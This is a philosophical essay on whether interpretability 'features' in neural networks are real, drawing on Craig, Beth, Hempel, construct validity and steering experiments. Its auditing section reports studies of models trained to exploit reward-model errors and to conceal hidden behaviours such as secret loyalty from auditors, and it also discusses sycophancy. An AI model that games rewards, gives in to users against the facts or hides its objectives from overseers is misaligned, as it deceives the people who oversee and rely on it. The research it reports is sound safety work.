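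The table's size doesn't affect the dilemma as Hempel stated it. The table only has to exist as a mathematical object for there to be a description without theoretical terms that has all the same observational consequences as the theory. But the table is too large to write down, so nobody can use it. A researcher who has tested a million prompts has filled in about one row in 10⁴¹ and has to predict the others by running the network or using a rule much shorter than the table.

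The psychologists Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence gave a similar reply to Skinner's argument. According to Hempel, they held that the function from stimuli to responses is too complex to grasp at once, so psychologists can discover it only by breaking it into simpler steps with variables in between. A network's layers already divide its function into steps. The largest Pythia model that Heap and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion parameters, whereas the table would need about 5 × 10⁵¹ probabilities. The weights are therefore a far shorter description that also makes no reference to features.

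### Two ways to eliminate a feature

Someone who wants to do without features can replace them with a table of the network's behaviour or with a description of its activations and weights. The two replacements are easy to confuse because neither uses the word "feature". Craig's theorem doesn't distinguish between them, since it applies whether we count activations as observational or as theoretical.

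A latent can easily be replaced by a description of activations. In the small autoencoder described earlier, "latent 1 is active" is equivalent to an inequality between activations, so we can substitute the inequality wherever that phrase appears, just as we can substitute "weight divided by volume" for "specific gravity". But the inequality describes activations inside the network, so the latent isn't a summary of the network's behaviour.

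Beth's definability theorem, which the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in the 1950s, makes the difference exact. On the account in van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, the theorem concerns a theory T with a basic vocabulary L and one further predicate P. There are two ways in which L might determine P:

- P is implicitly definable if any two models of T with the same objects and the same interpretation of L also agree on P. A model is a structure in which every sentence of T is true.
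- P is explicitly definable if T implies a sentence of the form "for every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)", where φ contains only vocabulary from L.

Beth proved that these conditions are equivalent in first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties. An explicit definition obviously fixes P. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so if L always fixes P, then P can be explicitly defined. The first direction provides a way to prove that no definition exists, known as Padoa's method, which is to find two models of T that agree on L but disagree on P.

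Now let P be "latent 1 is active". Suppose L includes the activations and T includes the encoder's weights. If two models of T have the same activations, latent 1 is active in both or in neither, and the inequality is the definition of P.

If L includes only inputs and outputs, and T does not specify the network's weights, Padoa's method shows that there is no definition. Suppose the step after a layer multiplies the layer's activations by weights and adds the results. Reversing the sign of everything that goes into the layer and of every weight that comes out of it gives a second network with the same output for every input, because the minus signs cancel. On an input where the first network has activations (3.2, 2.4, 0.1), the second has (−3.2, −2.4, −0.1). The value along latent 1's direction is 4.0 in the first network and −4.0 in the second, so the latent is active only in the first.

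The second network stores the same information with the signs reversed, and an autoencoder trained on it would find a matching latent. But a machine that looked up each answer in the table would also behave the same way, and it needn't have any layer for an autoencoder to analyse.

The result changes if T includes the weights of one particular network. Every input then determines the activations, which determine whether latent 1 is active. By Beth's theorem, there must be a definition in terms of inputs, which here is a list of all the prompts on which the latent is active. Hempel anticipated this dependence when he argued that asking whether a term is definable makes sense only relative to a set of assumptions. He also didn't require a definition to preserve meaning, as long as it picks out the same things. For example, scientists can define the chemical elements by the particles they consist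 of, although it took experiments to find this out.

By this standard the list of prompts is a legitimate definition, but it stops being correct when the weights change, and it could easily have 10⁴⁵ entries. Van Benthem discusses a similar problem about minds. Many philosophers believe that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically, but deny that mental terms have physical definitions. Where Beth's theorem applies, they can't consistently hold both views. Van Benthem suggests that they may be able to accept a physical definition if it is too unwieldy for anyone to grasp or use.

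The sentence "The network represents the Golden Gate Bridge" may not be definable even from activations. In a variation on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has an exact replica of the bridge, also called the Golden Gate Bridge. A network trained there on texts about the replica happens to end up with exactly the same weights as a network on Earth. Some theories of representation hold that what a network represents depends on what caused its training texts. If so, the two networks represent different bridges even though all their activations are the same, and by Padoa's method the sentence cannot be defined from activations. If only a network's internal workings matter, as other theories hold, the two networks represent the same thing and a definition may exist.

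A term can refer to something real although it can be eliminated. Hempel pointed out that fully definable terms still refer to real things if the theory that uses them is true. Objects have a specific gravity, for example, even though physicists could manage without the word. But this is a weak kind of reality, because a feature defined by a random direction and threshold has it too.

### Instrumentalism

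Instrumentalists hold that theoretical terms are tools for predicting observations and don't describe an unobserved part of the world. This is a stronger claim than that the terms are dispensable. The physicist Pierre Duhem defended a view of this kind in 1906. He thought that the purpose of physical theories was to represent experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, not to explain them.

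Some versions treat theoretical entities as useful fictions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that any philosopher of science in the last century seriously held this. It takes formalist versions more seriously. On these, theoretical terms are symbols in a calculus and refer to nothing, while the observational terms have their ordinary meaning. The mathematician Hermann Weyl was sympathetic to this idea, which he took from David Hilbert's philosophy of mathematics. (Constructive empiricists, by contrast, accept that theoretical claims are true or false but see no need to believe them.)

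An instrumentalist would treat "the bridge feature is active" as a step in predicting the output from a text. Instrumentalists can keep using the word "feature" because it saves work, and can cite Craig's theorem or the table as proof that it does nothing more.

Implying the right observations isn't enough to make a theory useful, though, because that is too easy. Hempel imagined a theory of learning that takes its axioms from an arbitrary branch of geometry and adds a sentence saying that if those axioms are true, rats learn in the ways we already know they do. The theory implies every known fact about how rats learn, but nobody would want it. A good theory should also organise the facts simply and suggest new ones, and an instrumentalist can accept these requirements without believing in the entities it describes.

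### Predictions that aren't deductions

Hempel presented the dilemma in order to reject it. His main objection was that Craig's theorem covers only deduction, while scientists also use theories for inductive inferences, in which the premises make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

His example is a small theory in which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air above 30 °C. In this theory, no observation proves that a substance is white phosphorus, so the theory has no observational consequences apart from logical truths, and Craig's axioms for it contain no information about the world. But a chemist who finds all five signs in a sample can reasonably conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and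 predict that it will burst into flame in warm air.

A theory of features could have the same form. Suppose its only claims are that whenever a certain feature is active, the model mentions fog, mentions the Pacific, describes things as orange and, if asked what it is, claims to be a bridge. No output proves that the feature is active, so the theory doesn't imply that any of these outputs will occur together. But after seeing the first three in a conversation, a researcher might guess that the feature is active and predict that the model will claim to be a bridge if asked what it is.

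Instrumentalists could instead try a direct rule of expecting the fourth sign when the first three occur together. This rule is well supported if researchers have often seen all four together. If nobody has asked the model what it is after seeing the other three, past observations of these outputs provide little support for the rule, while the theory still predicts the answer. Instrumentalists can avoid this problem by using the theory to make the prediction without believing that the feature exists, but then they are no longer replacing the word "feature" with a description of behaviour.

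Hempel's objection is weaker against the complete table, because someone who had the table could look up the model's answer without needing induction. But nobody will ever have it, so researchers, like the chemist, always have to predict unobserved cases from a tiny sample.

### What the replacement leaves out

In his 1965 article "Craig's Theorem", Putnam objected to the assumption that prediction is all scientists want. He thought they need theoretical terms mainly because they want to talk about things like viruses, radio stars and elementary particles. A set of axioms that can't mention viruses may predict every symptom, but virologists want a theory that describes the viruses themselves.

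Putnam needed only to show that the replacement leaves out something scientists care about, not that every theoretical term refers to something. An instrumentalist could therefore point out that physicists also wanted to talk about the ether, which turned out not to exist, without refuting him. The table of behaviour does leave something out, because it lists a network's answers without showing how the network arrives at them. Researchers can still ask how it does so if they describe the network in terms of activations and weights. Interpretability researchers who gave up the word "feature" could still study the whole network, whereas virologists who gave up "virus" would have had nothing else to investigate.

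Another objection is that Craig's axioms depend on the theory they replace. The program in the first step derives theorems from the original axioms, which include theoretical terms, so nobody could have found the list without the theory. If scientists revise the theory, they have to generate a new list, and the old one gives little indication of what to revise. Instrumentalists can reply that how someone finds an axiom doesn't affect whether it is true. The table is less vulnerable to this objection than Craig's axioms, because filling in a row requires only a run of the network and no theory of features.

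The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave a related argument about how theories grow. If temperature is defined entirely by the reading of a mercury thermometer, nothing has a temperature below mercury's freezing point or above its boiling point, and physicists who want to measure temperatures there have to change the definition. If the reading is only one sign of temperature, they can add other thermometers and still measure the same quantity. Hempel replied that changing a definition is not illogical. But he agreed that scientists benefit from treating theoretical entities as existing independently of their known signs, because this leads them to look for more signs.

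For example, people who thought of the bridge latent as a summary of how the model handles certain English sentences would have had less reason to test it on Japanese ones. An instrumentalist can reply that a useful fiction might suggest the same experiment. Even if that is right, the experiment's success still needs an explanation, and a list of separate regularities for English and Japanese doesn't provide one.

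### Edited and retrained networks

The table also leaves out what happens when someone changes the network. For example, two tiny networks might each take a number x, compute one intermediate value and output another number. Network A multiplies x by 1 and then by 6, while network B multiplies it by 2 and then by 3. Both output 6x, so their tables are identical.

If x is 1 and we add 1 to the intermediate value, as researchers do in steering, network A outputs (1 + 1) × 6 = 12, but network B outputs (2 + 1) × 3 = 9.

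Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further, also separates them. Suppose a researcher wants both networks to output 7 when x is 1. In one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error and to the weight's influence on the output. With a step size of 0.01, the results are:

| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
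|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 6 | 6 | 1.06 and 6.01 | 6.37 |
| Network B | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2.03 and 3.02 | 6.13 |

No description of the original behaviour, however complete, could have predicted these differences.

Instrumentalists might respond by making the table bigger, counting each edit as part of the input and adding rows for every possible setting of the weights. For a network with 6.9 billion weights of 16 bits each, the number of settings has about 33 billion digits. As before, the size is no objection in principle. But to find the right row, a researcher would have to know the network's weights, since "add 1 to the intermediate value" leads to 12 in one row and 9 in another. The bigger table therefore describes more than behaviour.

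An instrumentalist about features can accept this and appeal to the weights instead. The weights determine the result of every edit and, together with the training data and procedure, the result of fine-tuning, so in principle someone could calculate these results without mentioning features. In practice, calculating an edit's effect this way means running the edited network, so it gives no prediction before the run. The claim that a certain direction represents the bridge does predict something in advance, namely that removing the direction should reduce mentions of the bridge, even on texts nobody has tried yet.

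## Shorthand for behaviour or hidden cause

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about whether terms such as "drive" and "habit strength" named something inside an animal or only summarised its behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that their colleagues used "intervening variable" for both kinds of term. They proposed keeping that name for terms that only summarise relations among measured quantities, and using "hypothetical construct" for terms that refer to a supposed entity or process beyond those relations.

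### Resistance and electrons

Electrical resistance is an intervening variable. To say that a wire has a certain resistance is to say how much current will flow through it at a given voltage. An electron, by contrast, is supposed to be a thing, and the evidence for electrons doesn't exhaust what people mean by the word. MacCorquodale and Meehl gave three signs of a hypothetical construct:

- Statements about it contain words that people can't define in terms of the measured quantities.
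- The empirical laws that support it could be true even if the statements about it were false.
- Nobody can calculate its amount just by regrouping the terms of an empirical equation.

For example, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a fixed temperature. Physicists can derive this law from the hypothesis that gases consist of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, but the law could hold even if there were no particles. The part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the law is its surplus meaning, a term MacCorquodale and Meehl took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

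The psychologist Clark Hull calculated habit strength by multiplying four factors, which depended on the number of rewards, their size, their delay and the timing of the signal. The factor for N rewards was 1 − e^(−iN), where i is a constant. If i is 0.1, the factor is 0.63 after 10 rewards and 0.86 after 20. MacCorquodale and Meehl named this factor "cumulative reinforcement". They argued that asking whether it really exists could only mean asking whether responses depend on the number of rewards in the way the equation says.

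They also noted that the four factors can be grouped in 15 ways, each giving a different set of intervening variables but the same predictions. Convenience is the only reason to prefer one set. But if "habit strength" also refers to a change in the animal's nervous system, the theory can be false even if the equation fits perfectly.

Writers can add surplus meaning to a term without noticing. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a general term for basic strivings, but later say that it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that psychoanalysts never announced these new properties, and that the nervous system contains no pipes of fluid that could have them. They did not object to libido being unobservable, and they allowed that an undiscovered neural process might still behave as described.

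### Four claims about a language model

MacCorquodale and Meehl wrote about rats and people, so applying their distinction to language models is an extrapolation.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a model answers 400 questions correctly, researchers object to each answer, and the model abandons 120 of them. Its measured rate of sycophancy is 30%. This rate is an intervening variable, because the counts alone establish it and no discovery about the model's activations could refute it. But someone who says that the model gave in because it is sycophantic has added surplus meaning, since a percentage can't cause any of the cases it is calculated from.

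Researchers can compute a direction by averaging a layer's activations over conversations where the model gives in to the user, then subtracting the average over conversations where it doesn't. If the averages are (2.0, 1.0, 0.4) and (0.5, 1.5, 0.4), the direction is (1.5, −0.5, 0). This is also an intervening variable, though it summarises activations instead of behaviour. The name "the sycophancy direction" may only identify the prompts it came from, but people often mean that the model uses this direction when it gives in. The subtraction can't show that, because almost any two sets of prompts produce different averages.

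"Latent 4,217 is active" means that an inequality between activations holds, so the latent by itself is an intervening variable, a shorthand for measured quantities. Labelling it "Golden Gate Bridge" usually adds the claim that the network represents the bridge. That claim can be false even if the latent is reliably active on text about the bridge. For example, the latent labelled "references to coffee" is active on coffee words, but researchers found that it tracks the letters "coff".

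**"The model has this goal."** If someone claims that a model's goal is to please whoever grades its answers, the goal is normally a hypothetical construct, because the model could behave exactly as observed without having it. For instance, it might have learned a separate habit for each kind of question. "Goal" can also be used more cautiously, in the way Skinner used "state" for emotion. He specified the state only by the stimuli that produce it and its effects on responses. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted this as an intervening variable, because "state" meant only that the conditions were internal.

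How to classify a claim therefore depends on what the speaker means by it, not on whether anyone can look inside the system, since MacCorquodale and Meehl said that hypothetical constructs needn't be unobservable in principle. They advised checking that a hypothetical construct is compatible with what is known in the more basic science. In 1948, brain science was too immature to rule out much. For language models, the more basic facts are weights and activations, which anyone with access can read.

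### The argument from equal behaviour

A behaviourist might reply that surplus meaning is empty, and that every meaningful claim about a system's inner states is really a claim about what it would do. There is a simple argument against this view:

1. Two systems could behave in the same way in every possible situation.
2. Some claim about how they process information could still be true of one and false of the other.
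3. A claim that only summarises behaviour must be true of both systems or of neither.
4. Therefore, the claim about processing doesn't only summarise behaviour.

A network and its sign-reversed copy fit these premises, but a behaviourist could dismiss a difference in signs as trivial. The philosopher Ned Block gave a more striking example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence from the person, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

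The list, like the complete table of a network's behaviour, is far too long to write down, but the argument works as long as such a list is possible in principle. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had come up with every clever reply.

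Block answered the objection that programmers would deserve the credit for any intelligent machine. If they gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argued, the intelligence it showed would be its own. But if the lookup machine makes a pun, a programmer wrote that pun for that conversation.

Another objection is that Block had changed the meaning of "intelligent" by making it depend on internal processes. He answered with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once we learn this, we no longer take his play as evidence that he is a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by "genius".

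Even someone who thinks the lookup machine is intelligent should accept that it finds its replies in a list and that a person normally doesn't. That one difference in processing is enough for the argument from equal behaviour.

Block thought some internal differences don't matter. He thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently. By analogy, two networks could both represent the Golden Gate Bridge even if one used a direction and the other a curve.

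### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can build Block's machine, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks that behave the same way as each other. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre of an image, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a single picture, which shows everything the network does. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its values can be drawn as a picture too.

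One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and made variations on the networks behind the ones they chose. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

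The two networks drew the skull in different ways. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained irregular patterns, whose left and right sides matched only in the output layer, after 12 layers without symmetry. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these changes to print, but they say they tried to show both networks at their best, and they published the full set.

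They call what they found in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do work that one could do, such as drawing both halves of the face. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They compare it to badly written software that repeats the same code in many places.

The trained network might look disordered only because it stores tidy features along directions instead of in single neurons. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, because many of the patterns hardly resembled a skull. They also looked at the directions along which the activations varied most, and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull continued to change in sensible ways. These results don't rule out a hidden order that only a non-linear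 map would reveal, although such a map might create some of that order.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this kind of case as two representations that are equivalent when we only observe them but differ when we intervene. "The network uses the same information to draw both sides of the skull" is largely true of the evolved network and false of the trained one. We can't tell which network is which from a picture of the skull, but we can by changing the weights. So the claim isn't about behaviour, but there is still evidence for it.

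The evidence that large language models have fractured representations is much weaker. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. This suggests that the model didn't use one general method for adding, but six trials on an old model are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues accept that such mistakes may disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractures could remain. If so, researchers would need to look inside the models to find them.

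The two skull networks behave the same but differ inside, which shows that there are facts about internal processing beyond the facts about behaviour. A feature's label can still misdescribe those facts. One can check whether a neuron's picture is symmetric by comparing its values at mirrored points. But the network receives only coordinates and produces only colours, so the word "mouth" comes from people who recognise a skull in the picture. "Dark band below the centre" might describe the same neuron equally well.

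### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

If facts about a model's internals go beyond its behaviour, looking inside it might reveal things that conversation would miss. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began to exploit others it had learned about but never been trained to exploit.

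One would expect this if the model had acquired the goal of doing whatever reward models score highly. A list of the habits it was trained to have wouldn't predict it, so the surplus meaning of "goal" helps predict the behaviour here. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model might have picked up a separate habit from reading about each error.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. It is unclear how much the model's internals helped, because reading the training data could reveal the objective without any analysis of activations. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one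 team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. White-box tools, which use a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better adversarial training made audits harder.

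This suggests that current interpretability tools don't give auditors an advantage over careful questioning. It is weaker evidence about whether features are real, because the agent may just be better at questioning models than at interpreting latents. All 14 secrets are also ways of behaving, so the right prompt could expose any of them. A test designed to favour internal evidence would use models that give the same answers to every prompt an auditor could try, but would change differently with further training. Auditors would have to predict those changes, as someone who had seen inside the two skull networks could predict which one would survive a change to its weights.

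### Comparisons with simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting a concept in a text and for making a model write about it. The difference between two averages, computed in the same way as the sycophancy direction above, was among the best methods for detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the most effective way to make the model write about it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

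Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that weren't in the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes that used the autoencoder's latents, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

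Linear probes and differences between averages both use activations, so their success in these comparisons shows that internal evidence can be useful and that sparse autoencoders weren't the best way to extract it. Only prompting is a purely behavioural method, so the results don't support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that looking inside models isn't useful.

The comparisons also measure convenience, which matters most for intervening variables. Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests should use whichever direction works best. But a claim about a hypothetical construct should be judged by whether it is true, and good detection doesn't show that. A probe might detect a concept well by combining ten clues that the network never combines. A latent might pick out a variable that the network does use, but detect the concept poorly because the network also represents it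 in several other ways. Still, if simpler methods are more useful, supporters of autoencoders can't cite usefulness as evidence that latents match real features.

### Construct validity

Psychologists often wanted to measure attributes that no single observation defines, so they needed a way to support claims that have surplus meaning. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how evidence can show that a test measures such an attribute.

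"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would be none.) This is enough to use the test for predicting sweaty palms, but not to say that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

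Further results help to decide between these interpretations. The scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Psychologists now call agreement between different measures of the same attribute convergent evidence. They call the lack of a relationship with things that should be distinct from the attribute discriminant evidence.

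These predictions come from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the system, as in a Ramsey sentence. Cronbach and Meehl required that at least some of the laws involve observable things, and that the steps from the construct to its predictions be explicit and public.

Cronbach and Meehl also explained why a construct is often hard to replace with a description of behaviour. Psychologists developed one personality scale by studying patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone later turned out to score highly on it, as did professional actors and school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. It is hard to write a short description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. But Cronbach and Meehl argued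 that any clinician who knew the scale could have guessed these results from a rough idea of the personality trait behind it.

A nomological network can succeed even if the construct isn't a thing inside the person or model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this an advantage for measuring abilities such as reasoning in language models. He contrasts it with the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter account, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks interpretability research hasn't shown that complex abilities meet these conditions, but he allows that results about narrower concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, may partly support a realist view.

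### Testing the bridge label

Applying these ideas to the bridge latent is a further extrapolation. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page, attempts to apply them to sparse autoencoders in general. It lists predictions that a labelled feature should satisfy and finds most of them untested or only partly confirmed. The website doesn't name its author, and the page isn't based on a systematic survey of the research, so its verdicts are best treated as suggestions about what to check.

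One of its complaints is that the main evidence for a label is circular, because people write the label from the same texts they then cite to support it. This is a good objection to citing those texts, but many studies avoid the problem by testing labels on new ones. A more serious complaint is that researchers rarely check whether a feature stays inactive on closely related texts that don't fit the label.

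To see why this matters, suppose that researchers test three latents on 100 passages about each of three landmarks. The numbers are invented, and show how many passages activate each latent:

| | Golden Gate Bridge | Alcatraz | Brooklyn Bridge | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 90 | 10 | 5 | Golden Gate Bridge |
| Latent B | 90 | 85 | 5 | San Francisco landmarks |
| Latent C | 90 | 10 | 80 | Famous bridges |

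Researchers who tested only passages about the Golden Gate Bridge could give all three latents the same label. They need the other passages to tell the latents apart. The real bridge latent resembles latent A only when strongly active, according to Templeton and colleagues' ratings.

As with Hacking's two microscopes, convergent evidence should come from methods or texts with different weaknesses. Anthropic found, for example, that the latent was also active on Japanese, Chinese and Greek texts about the bridge. A latent that tracked only the English words "Golden Gate" should have been inactive on those texts, just as the "coff" latent would presumably be inactive on Japanese texts about coffee.

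Asking a second language model to check the label may not catch a mistake, because the second model could make it too. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a similar problem in social science, where researchers use language models to classify texts. Agreement with human judges shows that a model is reliable, but both could be wrong in the same way. In one study it describes, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted people were to each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with one another, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Two labellers could likewise agree that a latent is about coffee without checking whether it also responds to "coffins".

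Cronbach and Meehl also suggested putting rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose a latent is labelled "deception", and deception, as researchers define it, is unrelated to whether a text is fiction. If the latent correlates at 0.40 with being fiction, then at least 0.40² = 16% of its variance is unrelated to deception, so at most 84% reflects it. If the latent correlates at 0.60 with a careful but imperfect measure of deception, then 0.60² = 36% is a lower limit, though a tentative one because the latent and the measure might share some errors. Researchers could then report that between 36% and 84% of the latent's variance reflects deception, which is more informative than the label alone.

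When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the standard used to test the label, not in the label itself. Cronbach and Meehl describe how scientists sometimes correct the standard they began with. People first judged temperature by touch, and accepted mercury thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers gave more regular results, so we now trust them over touch. Researchers might likewise begin with human judgements about which texts are deceptive and later revise those judgements to fit a latent. To justify this, they would have to show that the revised concept makes better predictions. Otherwise, they would only be redefining the word to save the label.

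Some of those predictions should be about what the model does next, because researchers who say a network has a feature also claim that the network uses it. One test would be to collect texts that mention San Francisco and that human readers judge equally likely to go on to mention the bridge. If the network uses the bridge feature, it should name the bridge more often after the texts on which the latent is active.

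## Whether being able to manipulate a feature shows that it is real

Correct predictions don't prove that features are real, because a useful fiction can also lead to correct predictions. Hacking thought scientists have a better reason to believe in some things they can't see, because they can use them to change something else. In *Representing and Intervening*, he describes an experiment that looked for fractional electric charges on a small ball of the metal niobium. He learned that the physicists changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and concluded, "So far as I'm concerned, if you can spray them then they are real."

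Philosophers call this position entity realism, because it supports belief in entities without belief in any complete theory of them. Physicists have replaced their theory of the electron several times, and members of one team may use different models of it. To build an electron gun, they only have to agree on a few causal facts, such as the electron's charge. But Hacking's standard is stricter than his remark suggests. Testing whether electrons exist is not enough to meet it; physicists must rely on electrons to investigate something else, as they did when they searched for quarks in the niobium experiment.

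Someone who doubts that electrons exist could object that "spraying the ball with electrons" already assumes them, since people see only a device switching on and a charge changing. People can also manipulate a real thing while describing it falsely. In 1783 the chemist Joseph Priestley heated lead oxide in the gas we now call hydrogen and obtained metallic lead. He thought the metal had absorbed phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off. The gas he was manipulating was real, but nothing has the properties of phlogiston.

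The first of these objections is weak when applied to directions. Researchers who steer a network choose the direction themselves and can check the activations afterwards, so "has a high value along this direction" is realizable in Carnap's sense. They could still make Priestley's mistake, because being able to control a direction doesn't show that they have described it correctly.

### The argument from steering

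People who cite Golden Gate Claude as evidence for a bridge feature seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. When researchers add a multiple of a certain direction to a layer's activations, the model talks about the Golden Gate Bridge.
2. Therefore, the value along this direction can affect whether the model talks about the bridge.
3. Therefore, the network uses this value when it talks about the bridge without any intervention.
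4. Therefore, the value represents the bridge.

Step 2 holds if random directions of the same length don't have the same effect, but step 3 is weaker. Morphine relieves pain by acting on receptors in the nervous system, but this alone didn't show that the body regulates pain with anything similar. Researchers learned that it does when they isolated the first such substances in 1975. Lidocaine also relieves pain, by blocking channels that nerves need for signalling, but nobody has found that the body makes an equivalent. Since injecting either drug relieves pain, researchers have to tell the cases apart by measuring what the body produces and seeing what happens when they block it.

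Steering can also be too strong to show how the network normally works. Suppose that a later neuron computes ReLU(v − 20), where v is the value along a direction, and that v stays between 0 and 10 on ordinary text, so the neuron is always off. If a researcher adds 40 on a text where v is 5, the neuron's output rises to 25, which may change what the model writes. The direction would then affect the text through a neuron that is never active without steering. Real experiments also go far outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet identify with the Golden Gate Bridge by setting the latent to ten times its highest natural value.

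### Natural values of two latents

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested step 3 on two latents in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small open model. Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in 2025 by asking the model's base version for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One latent tended to be more active on known names and the other on unknown names. Adding the second latent's direction made the model decline to answer, which suggests that the model uses this latent to determine whether it has enough information to answer.

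Che and Li reproduced both findings. Given one known and one unknown name of the same type, the unknown-entity latent ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, and the known-entity latent about 87%. When steered with the unknown-entity latent, the model declined to answer 79% of 400 questions about unknown names, up from 33% without steering.

This steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activations themselves, and it pushes the latent to about 118. Without steering, the latent's median value was about 5 and its highest value on 400 questions was 31.7. Che and Li therefore set the latent to fixed values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions about unknown names:

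| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Questions the model declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 (95th percentile of natural values) | 38.5% |
| 117.8 (the value that steering reaches) | 49.0% |

The rise of 1.5 percentage points at the natural value could easily be chance. The rise at the high value is clear but much smaller than the 46 points from the original steering, probably because that steering also changed every later token of the prompt. Only the latent's value differs between the table's rows, so the table is better evidence about the natural range than a comparison with the original steering would be.

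Che and Li also ran interchange interventions. They paired 148 questions about known names with 148 questions of the same type about unknown names. In what they call installation, they copied the latent's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one. In removal, they copied it the other way. Write Y(c, z) for the share of questions of type c that the model declines when the latent has value z. Let c₁ be the questions about unknown names and c₀ those about known names, with natural values z₁ and z₀. Then:

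installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]

removal = [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]

Each score is the change in the number of questions Gemma declined, divided by the difference between the two kinds of question without intervention. Gemma declined 86 of the questions about unknown names and 45 of those about known names, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's values made it decline 5 more, so the installation score is 5/41, or 0.12. Removal made it decline 3 fewer, for a score of 0.07. The known-entity latent scored 0.05 for installation and 0.20 for removal.

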